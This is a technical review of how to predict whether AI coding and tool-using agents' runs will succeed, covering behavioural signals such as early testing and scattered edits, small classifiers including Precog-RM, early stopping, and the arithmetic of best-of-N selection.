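### Repeated attempts at the same task

Best-of-N selection compares attempts by one agent at one task. CoderForge-Preview is closer to this situation than a leaderboard is, because it contains several runs on many of its tasks. A study of 77,169 of these runs tested more than 30 hypotheses about behaviour, using the 3,381 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts.

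Each hypothesis concerns a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the agent edited three or more files in the first 30% of the run. The comparison takes pairs of a passing and a failing run on the same task in which only one run has the feature, and counts how often the feature points to the right run. This share is called the concordance, and chance gives 50%. A feature qualified as a signal if it was related to success across all the runs (p < 0.05) and its concordance exceeded 55%. Six features qualified, including these five:

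| Feature in the first 30% of the run | More common in | Concordance | Pairs | Highest possible within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% of shell commands run tests | failures | 56.3% | 12,286 | 0.56 |
| Over 20% of shell commands run tests | successes | 56.7% | 10,736 | 0.56 |
| More than five shell commands that are not tests | failures | 57.5% | 11,369 | 0.57 |
| The same command run twice | failures | 59.6% | 6,510 | 0.55 |
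| Edits to three or more files | failures | 63.7% | 2,428 | 0.53 |

The last column follows from the other figures. Concordance leaves out pairs in which both runs have the feature or neither does, while AUROC counts those pairs as half. If a fraction f of all the pairs differ on a feature with concordance c, then

within-task AUROC = 0.5 + f × (c − 0.5)

The total number of pairs is at least 12,286, because that many differ on the first feature. For scattered edits, f is then at most 2,428/12,286, or 0.20, and the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.137 = 0.53. Scattered edits have the highest concordance of the five features but are the least useful for ranking attempts, because most pairs don't differ on them.

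Scattered edits are more strongly associated with failure when they touch more files. Concordance was 58.0% for editing at least two files, 63.7% for at least three, 67.7% for at least four and 71.4% for at least five. This pattern makes a real connection with failure more plausible. An agent that edits five files early on has probably not located the bug. But only 322 pairs differed on whether the agent edited at least five files, so this measure would rarely help to choose a run.

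The 55% cut-off is arbitrary, yet it mostly determined which features counted as signals, because with 77,169 runs even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Opening the file named in an error message had a concordance of 54.9% and did not qualify, although it hardly differs from a feature at 56.3%. Testing more than 30 hypotheses also makes it more likely that some signals appeared by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain concordances near 60% over thousands of pairs, but the evidence for features just above the cut-off is weaker, particularly because many pairs share a run or a task and so are not independent.

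Three of the five features also depend partly on length. The first 30% of a run is 60 messages in a 200-message run but only 30 in a 100-message run, so the longer run has more chances to repeat a command or edit a third file. Length probably explains only part of these three features' concordance, because failed runs contained more shell commands in only 53% of same-task pairs. The two features based on the share of tests don't have this problem, and the share of early commands that ran tests was also higher in successful runs in the two other parts of the dataset with mixed outcomes. None of the figures directly measures how well a developer could stop runs early, because a developer can't tell where the first 30% of a run ends until the run is over.

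An earlier version of the comparison used 2,000 runs and gave quite different answers:

| Feature | Concordance, 2,000 runs | Concordance, 77,169 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same command run twice | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| More than five shell commands that are not tests | 48.8% | 57.5% |
| Under 40% of shell commands run tests | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| A long stretch of reasoning at the start | 59.5% | 51.0% |
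| Tests run before installing dependencies | 65.4% | 53.7% |

The strongest signal in the small sample fell below the cut-off in the large one, while two features that had looked useless passed it. A sample of 2,000 runs probably contains few tasks with both a passing and a failing attempt, so estimates that compare attempts at the same task are noisy. Findings about behaviour from a few hundred runs deserve at least as much caution.

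### Reading before editing

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents that gather context before editing succeed more often. The CoderForge pairs seem to contradict this. Failing runs viewed a file before editing it slightly more often than passing runs did (48.2% concordance with success), and they also searched the code before editing slightly more often (47.5%).

Mehtiyev and Assunção compare different agents, and in their data the agents that edit immediately include some of the oldest and weakest models. But the CoderForge figures come from comparing attempts at the same task, which may involve equally careful reading of the code. Values this close to 50% suggest that reading first makes little difference between such attempts, and they give little support to the claim that it does harm.

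The features also measure different things. Mehtiyev and Assunção record when the first edit occurs. The CoderForge features record whether the agent views or searches before it edits, and a struggling agent has many chances to do this as it repeatedly searches, edits and tests. The two sources agree that an early first edit is more common in failing runs. In the CoderForge pairs, making the first edit within the first 15% of the run had a concordance of 42.8% as a sign of success, so the failing run was the early editor in 57.2% of the pairs that differed. Run length also affects this measure, because an edit at step 10 falls within the first 15% of a 100-step run but not of a 50-step run.

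Differences in task difficulty can also make searching first look more useful than it is. *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal* (Thakur, 2026) analysed 48,580 runs by 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified. In early SWE-agent submissions, GPT-4 succeeded in 25% of runs that searched the code before editing and 12% of runs that edited first. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 40% and 28%. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the gap shrank from 12 or 13 percentage points to one or two. Claude 3.5 did better when it edited first than GPT-4 did when it searched first, so the choice of model mattered more than the order of work.

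### Signals that change with the agent

A signal that predicts success for one agent may not predict it for another. Thakur looked for features that predict success across models and scaffolds. The most consistent was vocabulary richness, the number of different words in the agent's written reasoning divided by total words. In 2,904 SWE-agent runs, 10.7% of the quarter with the lowest richness succeeded, compared with 60.2% of the quarter with the highest. One failed run contained only 127 different words out of 2,195 because the agent kept declaring that its changes looked good while it repeated the same error.

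Part of this difference comes from length, since longer texts repeat more words and failed runs tend to be longer. When Thakur adjusted for length, Cohen's d (the gap between the two group averages in standard deviations) fell from 0.89 to 0.59. If richness follows a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, a d of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66.

Vocabulary richness was higher in successful runs for all seven combinations of model and scaffold that Thakur checked, but the effect size (d) ranged from 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands to 0.22 for GPT-5 in the same scaffold. Other signals were less stable. In SWE-agent runs, errors that became more frequent over the run, hedging phrases such as "maybe", and repeated visits to the same files were signs of failure, but in OpenHands runs these signals were weak or inconsistent. Thakur attributes this difference to how the scaffolds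 work: SWE-agent prompts the model to reason at length in writing, while OpenHands relies more on structured tool calls and leaves less text to measure.

A classifier trained on one agent may therefore need retraining for another, even when both work on the same tasks. Thakur did not compare repeated attempts at the same task, so task difficulty may still explain some of the effect of vocabulary richness, because agents stuck on hard tasks may repeat themselves more.

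### Checks before finishing and checks that come too late

Outside coding, the clearest finding concerns verification. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AutoTraceGT. Language models read runs, label the behaviours in them and group the labels into categories until further runs add few new ones. A language model then marks which categories appear in each run, and a regression relates these marks to the run's outcome. Categories with positive coefficients are associated with failure, and those with negative coefficients with success.

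In web-browsing runs from the Go-Browse dataset, clicking a visible button or link was associated with success (coefficient −2.59), while clicking and then closing the task without verifying the result was associated with failure (+3.28). Lu and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the agent checks the state of the page before it declares the task complete. They found a similar pattern in SWE-agent runs, where looking around the code and then writing a minimal script to reproduce the bug was associated with success (−1.82). In customer-service runs, so was acting only after obtaining the customer's consent and reconciling the records (−0.99).

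The direction of these coefficients is more informative than their size, because the regression's categories overlap. The runs also come from different tasks, and an agent may find easy tasks easier to verify. A language model classified which checks were substantial, and it may be more likely to dismiss a check in a run that is visibly going wrong.

Failed runs often go wrong early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Human annotators, working from a language model's draft, marked the error that decided each run's outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median run was 27 steps long, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. Half of the runs had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12.

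Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point where they had effectively failed. In 28% of all failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in 24% it kept repairing the wrong problem. These extra tests, searches and edits help explain why failed runs are long and why a simple count of good habits can be misleading.

Whether an agent makes a mistake does not separate failed runs from successful ones very well either. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. The agent's response to errors looks more informative. The agent responded to at least one sign of an error before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed runs. Some of this gap may come from the method. The annotators worked backwards from complete runs, and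 in failed runs they counted only the part before the point of no recovery, which left the agent less time to respond.

Successful and failed runs are also hard to tell apart while they are in progress. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs along with the task's requirements, it recognised only 28.8% of those that could no longer recover. Without the requirements, it recognised 18.2%.

### Failures that look like sound work

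In some failed runs, the agent does nothing obviously wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that 59% to 67% of failed runs edited all the files that the reference fix changes, compared with 92% to 96% of successful runs. Editing the right files is a good sign but does not guarantee success, and a classifier cannot check for it without the reference fix.

Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each needed only a small change to one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one task, saving and reloading a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled its resolution on certain screens. The agent found the right file and understood the doubling, then changed four files in the display code to prevent it. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The patches for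 these tasks ran and passed the agents' own tests, but they usually fixed a symptom rather than its cause.

### What happens when agents have to change their behaviour

A behaviour can help with selecting runs even if it doesn't cause success. If runs with early tests pass more often, a developer can prefer those runs even if the testing contributed nothing. But rewarding early tests in training makes the agent run more of them, which raises the true success rate only if the tests help. Agents may also learn a superficial version of the rewarded behaviour. The comparisons so far are based only on what agents chose to do, so they can't establish whether the behaviour helps.

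*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that changed a behaviour and measured the result. The researchers first observed six models, all in the same simple scaffold, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files on 97.6%. When agents wrote test files, they ran them more often on the tasks they failed (6.45 times on average) than on those they solved (4.82 times), which may be another effect of task difficulty.

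They then changed the prompt for four models. They told two that seldom or only sometimes wrote test files to write at least one, and two that usually wrote them to write none:

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the agent changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
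| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of the four changes is statistically significant. The result is clearest for GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction on nearly every task and solved the same number of tasks as before. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. This suggests that rewarding GPT-5.2 for writing test files would have made it use more computation (its output grew by about 20%) without solving more tasks.

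The results are less certain for the two models that stopped writing tests. Together they gained 91 tasks and lost 113 when they stopped, which suggests a small benefit from test files but could also be due to chance. The intervals extend to a loss of about six percentage points, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the two conditions are equally effective. Stopping did reduce computation. Kimi K2 Thinking processed 49% fewer input tokens, the units of text a language model reads.

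The experiment's instructions concerned new test files, so the agents could still run the project's existing tests or check their work with short commands. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the early testing in the CoderForge runs helps. Each model attempted each task only once under each prompt, and for some models the scaffold version or the service that supplied the model changed along with the prompt. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

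Evidence on other behaviours is more limited. *From Plan to Action* (2026) removed phases from the plans that coding agents received and added reminders to follow them. It concludes that agents don't need to follow a plan strictly and don't always benefit from doing so, although plans with missing or badly ordered phases can hinder them. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent. The OpenHands prompt prescribes an eight-phase workflow in 5,602 characters, while SWE-agent's prompt is about 350 characters long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 19.4 percentage points higher in OpenHands, but Claude 4 Sonnet's was only 3.8 points higher. The scaffolds also provide different tools, so the workflow may not explain either gap.

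Interrupting repetition may be more promising. Thakur describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, added a component that detects when an agent is looping and intervenes. LangChain gained 13.7 percentage points on a command-line benchmark by tuning its scaffold for one model, but how much of that gain came from the loop detector is unknown.

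## How accurately small classifiers predict success

Most single signs of success only weakly distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A classifier can combine many signs, and published results for small classifiers range from modest to very good. The best results come from classifiers whose training data included labelled runs of the task being judged, and the weaker ones from classifiers trained on a mixture of tasks and agents.

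### Twelve counts and the identity of the agent

The LightGBM classifier that Banerjee and Raichura trained on twelve counts is a fair example of the general kind. They built it to study how consistently agents behave, not to choose between runs. They trained it on four fifths of their 9,191 software-engineering runs, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated until every run had a score from a classifier that had not trained on it. Part of its pooled AUROC of 0.690 may come from differences between the six agents, and the figures for each agent show how large that part could be:

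| Agent | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 38% |
| SWE-agent with Llama 405B | 1,191 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 25% |
| SWE-agent with Llama 70B | 2,000 | 17% |
| SWE-agent with Llama 8B | 2,000 | 15% |

A classifier that ignored the agent's behaviour and scored each run by its agent's overall success rate would reach an AUROC of 0.65, calculated from the success-failure pairs implied by the table, with ties counted as half. A classifier that could only tell Claude runs from the rest would reach 0.63. Knowing which agent produced a run would therefore be enough to account for most of the gap between chance (0.5) and 0.690. The remaining 0.04 must come from something else, possibly the quality of the work or the difficulty of the task.

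The twelve features don't include the agent's name, but together they may be enough to identify it. Badertdinov and Golubev could usually identify an agent among 111 from its average behaviour, though they used richer features than these counts. If Claude's messages tend to differ in length from Llama's, for example, LightGBM could use message length to score Claude-like runs higher. That would raise the pooled AUROC without helping to choose between two runs by Claude.

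Another result from the same paper fits this explanation. Banerjee and Raichura used SHAP to split the classifier's prediction for each run into a contribution from each feature. They measured how similar these contributions were across an agent's runs, on a scale where 1 means that the contributions always have the same proportions. The two Claude models and GPT-4o scored 0.77 to 0.83, and the three Llama agents scored 0.07 to 0.09. When they compared the standardised features directly, the gap disappeared, and all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54. Banerjee and Raichura interpret the gap as a difference in how consistently the agents behave, but acknowledge that it is confounded with the choice of scaffold, since all three Llama agents ran in SWE-agent. One would also expect the gap if the classifier had learned to recognise a group of agents and raised the score of each of their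 runs for the same reasons.

The data split may also have helped the classifier recognise tasks. It balanced the five parts by outcome but did not keep attempts at the same task together, so the classifier could train on some attempts at a task and score the others. Counts contain less information about a task than text does, but some could still identify it. For instance, the longest message in every attempt at a task might be the contents of the same large file, so its length could identify the task. A stricter test would put all attempts at a task in the same part and compute the AUROC only over pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task. Until someone does that, 0.690 is best treated as an upper estimate of how well these counts indicate the quality of a run.

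### Predicting a pass rate is an easier problem

*TRAJEVAL* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used simpler classifiers to predict the pass rate of each of seven language models, with an average error of 0.87 to 2.06 percentage points, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. It analysed 16,758 coding runs in three scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified and on PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four programming languages.

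The classifiers use six features that compare a run with the reference patch, which is the fix the project's developers adopted. The features are precision and recall at each of three stages (searching for files, reading functions and editing functions). Recall is the share of the relevant items that the agent reached, and precision is the share of the items it reached that were relevant. Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. An agent that opens ten files, including the right one, has a search recall of 1 and a search precision of 0.1. If it then edits one of the two functions and nothing else, its edit recall is 0.5 and its edit precision is 1.

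A logistic regression turns the six numbers into a probability:

P(success) = σ(β₀ + β₁m₁ + … + β₆m₆)

Here m₁ to m₆ are the features, the β values are weights learned from labelled runs, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each language model. Edit recall had the largest average weight (1.22), followed by search recall (0.90) and read recall (0.78), while the precision weights were all below 0.25. Missing relevant code therefore seems to affect success more than looking at unnecessary code.

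A model's predicted pass rate was the average of the probabilities of success over all its test runs. An average can be right even if the individual predictions are poor, because runs scored too high offset runs scored too low. Even the Flat classifier from the earlier example, which cannot rank runs, would predict the pass rate perfectly.

The set-up also makes a small error likely. Logistic regression of this kind normally makes its average prediction equal the pass rate in its training data, whatever the features are. Kim and colleagues split the tasks 60/40 so that each model solved a similar share in both parts, which made the training pass rate a good guess for the test part. In SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, the classifier predicted that GPT-5 would solve 69.2% of the test tasks, and GPT-5 solved 67.2%. GPT-5's rate on the full benchmark was 66.0%, which implies about 65% on the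 training part. Using that training rate as the prediction, without looking at the test runs, would also have missed by about two points.

Prediction is harder when the pass rate may change between training and testing. With SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, the average error in the predicted pass rate rose from 1.20 points to 2.73 when the test runs came from repositories not seen in training. On PolyBench, classifiers trained on Python and JavaScript were off by 8.83 points on TypeScript and Java, and GPT-5's predicted pass rate was 18.4 points too high. The predictions still ranked the models correctly, which would help someone compare models but not choose among GPT-5's patches.

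Computing the features also requires the reference patch, which is the task's known solution, although Kim and colleagues set out to predict success without it. They list this requirement among the limitations as a reason the method can't be used at deployment.

Even when the reference patch is available, the features describe only where the agent worked, so two runs that edit the same function in different ways get the same values for the edit stage. This is a serious limitation for strong models. Among GPT-5's 163 failed runs in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, 68% had edited at least half of the functions in the reference patch, so most of its failures were in roughly the right place. Conversely, about 9% of successful runs had an edit recall below 0.8, some because the agent changed only part of what the developers had changed and some because it fixed the bug somewhere else.

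Other attempts at a task could partly replace the reference patch. On 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful models changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore listed the files that at least three of six other models had opened, and told GPT-5 when it was looking at one of them. About half of these confirmations were for files outside the reference patch. GPT-5's pass rate rose from 66% to 69%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). They didn't use the list to score finished runs, but building it required no labels.

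### Classifiers fitted to one task

*Divergent Paths* tests the task-specific approach on runs from tool-using agents, not coding agents. The tasks come from Tau2-Bench (customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company), BFCLv3 (multi-step function calling) and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis). Three language models each made 50 runs per task. For each model, the tests include only tasks with at least five successes and five failures, so they don't cover tasks that an agent solves once in 50 attempts, where finding the one good run would be most useful.

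In the paper, each combination of task and model has its own classifiers, trained on about 33 labelled runs and tested on the other 17 or so. Two of the classifiers use the average of a run's embeddings. The simpler one computes the mean of these averages for successful runs and for failed runs, then scores a new run by which mean its own average resembles more. The other, an RBF support vector machine, separates the two groups with a curved boundary. A third classifier represents a run as a path through clustered states and uses the states, or short sequences of states, in that path.

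The next table gives the best of these simple classifiers for each benchmark and model, alongside Precog-RM, the paper's own model, which received the same labelled runs:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Best simple classifier (AUROC) | Precog-RM (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Tau2-Bench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Tau2-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 0.92 | 0.93 |
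| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| AgentClinic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 |

These are within-task AUROCs for a single model's runs, so 0.92 here is a far stronger result than 0.92 over pooled runs. The best simple classifier is picked after seeing the test results, which slightly inflates the scores in that column.

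The order of the steps improved predictions surprisingly little. On most of the nine combinations, the third classifier did about as well when it only recorded which states a run visited as when it also used their sequence. The exception was GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where adding pairs of consecutive states raised the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.95. The agent's written reasoning didn't improve predictions either in the one case the researchers could check, Qwen3-Next-80B on Tau2-Bench. The reasoning alone gave an AUROC of 0.89, but adding it to the actions and results left the score at about 0.91.

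AgentClinic is harder to predict partly because the same interview can lead to a right or a wrong diagnosis. The researchers removed the final diagnosis from 200 runs per model and had the same model make it again ten times from the same interview. With GPT-5-mini, the ten diagnoses were all right or all wrong in only 40% of the runs, and in 34% they were about as likely to be right as wrong. The researchers calculated that even a perfect reader of the interview could not exceed an AUROC of 0.89 for GPT-5-mini, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V3.2 or 0.95 for Qwen3-Next-80B. For GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer model, 95% of runs gave consistent diagnoses and the limit was 0.99. A stronger agent can therefore be easier to judge, because it uses what it has found out more reliably.

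### Comparing a run with known passes and failures

A separate classifier for each task learns nothing that carries over to the next task, and 33 labelled runs are a lot to collect. Precog-RM is meant to learn a general way of comparing runs by training on many tasks, so that a new task needs only a few labelled examples. It scores a run in four steps.

First, a fixed text encoder converts each action and each result into an embedding, so a run of T steps becomes a list of 2T vectors.

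Next, a small neural network shrinks each vector from 3,072 numbers to 128 and passes the vectors through a two-layer transformer, which adjusts each one based on the others. The network then averages the adjusted vectors into a single vector z for the whole run. It receives no information about the order of the steps. A version with this information performed worse on Tau2-Bench (0.81 against 0.91), and shuffling the steps barely changed that version's results, so it had not learned to use the order.

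The third step uses labelled runs of the same task. Precog-RM averages the z vectors of the successful runs to get a pass prototype, and those of the failed runs to get a fail prototype.

Finally, it measures the distance from the new run's z to each prototype and converts the two distances into a probability with a function called softmax:

P(pass) = e^(−d_pass) / (e^(−d_pass) + e^(−d_fail))

A run equally far from both prototypes gets a success probability of 0.5. If the run is 1.2 units from the pass prototype and 2.6 from the fail prototype, the difference is 1.4 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or 0.80. Only the difference between the distances matters, so a run very unlike every known run can still get a score near 0 or 1.

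Training simulates this situation in 10,000 rounds, called episodes. Each episode picks a training task at random, forms the prototypes from four successful and four failed runs, and scores eight other runs of the same task. It then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, which for each run is −log(probability given to the correct outcome). For the run with a score of 0.80, the penalty is 0.22 if the run passed and 1.61 if it failed. The network is fixed after training, so Precog-RM only has to compute two averages for a new task.

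This works with very few examples. The following table gives the within-task AUROC on tasks that were not part of the training, averaged over the three agents:

| Labelled runs of each outcome | Tau2-Bench: Precog-RM | Tau2-Bench: best simple classifier | BFCLv3: Precog-RM | BFCLv3: best simple classifier | AgentClinic: Precog-RM | AgentClinic: best simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
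| 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With two successful and two failed runs as examples, Precog-RM roughly matches or beats the simple classifiers with eight of each. Its advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows, and with about 33 labelled runs it is only a point or two in most cases.

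"One run of each outcome" can be more expensive than it sounds. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the expected number of runs needed to see both a success and a failure is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

That is 3 runs when p is 0.5, but about 10 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

### New models and new benchmarks

Precog-RM transfers fairly well to agents that it did not train on. When it trained on runs from a single model, its average AUROC on runs by the other two was 0.795. Training on two models raised this to 0.835 on the third, close to the figure of about 0.86 for models it had trained on. The extra model added no new tasks, so the gain must come from the greater variety of behaviour. However, transfer was made easier because Precog-RM still received four successful and four failed runs by the new model on each test task, so only its way of comparing runs had to carry over.

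It does not transfer to new benchmarks. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, provides the right comparison:

| Training data | Tau2-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| None (random weights) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

When Precog-RM was trained on two of the benchmarks and tested on the third, it did worse than an untrained network. It seems to learn which differences between runs matter in one kind of work and to discard differences that matter in another. Training on two other benchmarks instead of one made little difference in most cases. Using Precog-RM on legal research, for example, would therefore require training runs from legal research. None of the three benchmarks involves fixing software, so its accuracy on coding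 runs is unknown.

The random network scored 0.83 on Tau2-Bench without training, using four labelled runs of each outcome. Random weights preserve much of the similarity between embeddings, so most of the predictive power must come from the text encoder and the eight labelled runs. Training on the right benchmark raises scores by 0.07 to 0.12.

### Why general signs are weaker

A general classifier has to give each sign a single meaning across all tasks. The same action can be right on one task and wrong on another. Imagine two customer-service tasks in which the agent may or may not issue a refund, with 20 runs of each:

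| | Refund issued | No refund issued |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: the customer is entitled to a refund | 9 of 10 runs succeed | 1 of 10 runs succeeds |
| Task 2: the customer is not entitled to a refund | 1 of 10 runs succeeds | 9 of 10 runs succeed |

Across both tasks, half of the runs with a refund succeed, as do half of those without one, so a general classifier learns to ignore refunds. A classifier fitted to either task alone learns that the refund nearly determines whether a run succeeds, and its AUROC is 0.90. It does not need the shop's refund policy, because it learns from the labelled runs which choice leads to success.

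In a customer-service benchmark, such decisions are easy to see in the log. An agent succeeds on Tau2-Bench if it leaves the shop's database in the right state and tells the customer what it should, and the log shows the function calls it uses to change the database. Such decisions are harder to see in coding runs, where a tiny edit can determine the outcome. Sahoo and colleagues compared coding runs with known successes on the same task and reached an AUROC of 0.77 at best. Their method used no failed runs as examples and differed in other ways too, but the result is still a reason not to expect 0.92 from a per-task classifier on SWE-bench.

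The difference between 0.69 and 0.92 has at least two possible causes: the kind of work and the access to labelled runs of the same task. No experiment here separates their effects. The random-weights result suggests that the labelled runs matter a lot, at least on Tau2-Bench.

Some developers already have labelled runs of the same task. Those who train an agent by reinforcement learning usually run it on the same tasks several times, and a team that tests its agent on a fixed set of tasks reruns them after every change. Someone who asks an agent to fix a new bug has no earlier attempts at that task to learn from.

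A task-specific classifier is often of limited use for best-of-N selection because its training data includes labelled successes, which already solve the task. A developer who has one solution usually doesn't need another, and if tests supplied the label, the same tests can check the remaining runs. The classifier is more useful when each further run or check is expensive, or when a changed version of the agent will face the same task. For a new task with no labels, the developer has to rely on general signs of success or on a larger model that reads the run.

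### Predicting the outcome before the end

To stop a run early, a classifier has to predict its outcome from its first steps. Evidence of success or failure appears earlier in some tasks than in others, so a useful classifier needs to be able to defer its prediction.

*EarlyEval*, the system by Shi and colleagues for coding agents, has separate predictors for success and failure, and a run continues when neither is confident. Having two predictors makes sense because a long series of repeated errors may be a good reason to expect failure, but the absence of repeated errors is a poor reason to expect success. A developer who wants a correct patch also loses more by stopping a run that would have succeeded, which throws the patch away, than by letting a hopeless run continue, which only wastes computation.

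Precog-RM uses one score and two thresholds. The researchers trained a variant of it on runs cut off at random points, while the labelled runs that form the prototypes remained complete. The variant rescores a run after every step. With a threshold of 0.9, it stops the run and predicts success if the score rises above 0.9, and predicts failure if the score falls below 0.1. In terms of distance, the run has to be about 2.2 units closer to one prototype than to the other. The results on new tasks were:

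| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped early | Correct predictions among them | Wrong predictions per 100 runs | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.9 | 45% | 84% | 7 | 20% |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.8 | 69% | 74% | 18 | about 40% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.9 | 37% | 90% | 4 | 16% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.8 | 56% | 77% | 13 | about 30% |

The number of wrong predictions can be calculated from the two columns before it. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 roughly doubles the savings, but it also produces about two and a half times as many wrong predictions on Tau2-Bench and more than three times as many on BFCLv3.

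The scores are also overconfident. If they were calibrated, at least 80% of the predictions made at a threshold of 0.8 would be correct, but the actual figures are 74% and 77%. Repeated scoring probably contributes to this, because a 30-step run has 30 chances to cross the threshold and a single misleading step is enough to end it. A developer who wants 90% accuracy on customer-service runs would therefore need to check a threshold of 0.9 against completed runs before relying on it.

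On AgentClinic, the early predictions were close to chance at every threshold. Precog-RM made them less often there, stopping 25% of runs at a threshold of 0.8. When the log contains little evidence of the outcome, an undecided region can therefore reduce the number of unreliable predictions, but those that remain may still be close to chance.

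## The arithmetic of choosing the best of N runs

How much a success classifier helps with best-of-N selection depends on both the agent and the classifier, and simple arithmetic gives the limits.

### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A random choice among N runs succeeds with probability p, however large N is. This is the floor. The ceiling is the probability that at least one run succeeds:

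ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Only a judge that never errs reaches the ceiling. A real selector usually scores between the floor and the ceiling, and the share of that gap it recovers is a useful measure of its quality. It can score below the floor if it tends to prefer failed runs.

Papers use different names for the floor and ceiling. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) calls them "Uniform" and "Oracle". *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents*, a 2024 blog post from the cloud-computing company Nebius, calls the ceiling "best-of-N", so a figure with that label may be one that no real selector achieved. In that post, the ceiling for a GPT-4o coding agent was nearly twice the floor at five runs.

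The formula applies to one task at a time, so using the average p for a whole benchmark overstates the ceiling. If half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.75 for two runs, but the actual ceiling is (0.99 + 0.19)/2 = 0.59. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that a small Llama model succeeded in an average of 27% of its attempts on a set of maths problems. Ten attempts would reach a ceiling of 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the measured ceiling was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

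### Two runs

With N = 2 there are three cases. Both runs succeed with probability p², and any choice is right. Both fail with probability (1 − p)², and any choice is wrong. Exactly one succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), and the selector then has to pick it. The probability that it does is the within-task AUROC, A, because that is how AUROC is defined. Therefore

success = p² + 2p(1 − p)A = p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

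With p = 0.5, a classifier with A = 0.6 raises success from 0.50 to 0.55, and one with A = 0.9 raises it to 0.70. A perfect classifier would raise it to 0.75. The largest possible gain over random choice is p(1 − p), and a classifier achieves a fraction 2A − 1 of it, which is 20% when A is 0.6 and 80% when A is 0.9. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result as a special case of a formula for any N.

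### Only mixed-outcome tasks count

The gain p(1 − p)(2A − 1) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5, so selection helps only on tasks with mixed outcomes. Some papers report gains on those tasks alone, which makes the gains look larger. In the runs that Wang and colleagues used, 148 of 500 tasks had mixed outcomes, so a gain of 10 percentage points on those tasks would be a gain of about 3 points on the whole benchmark.

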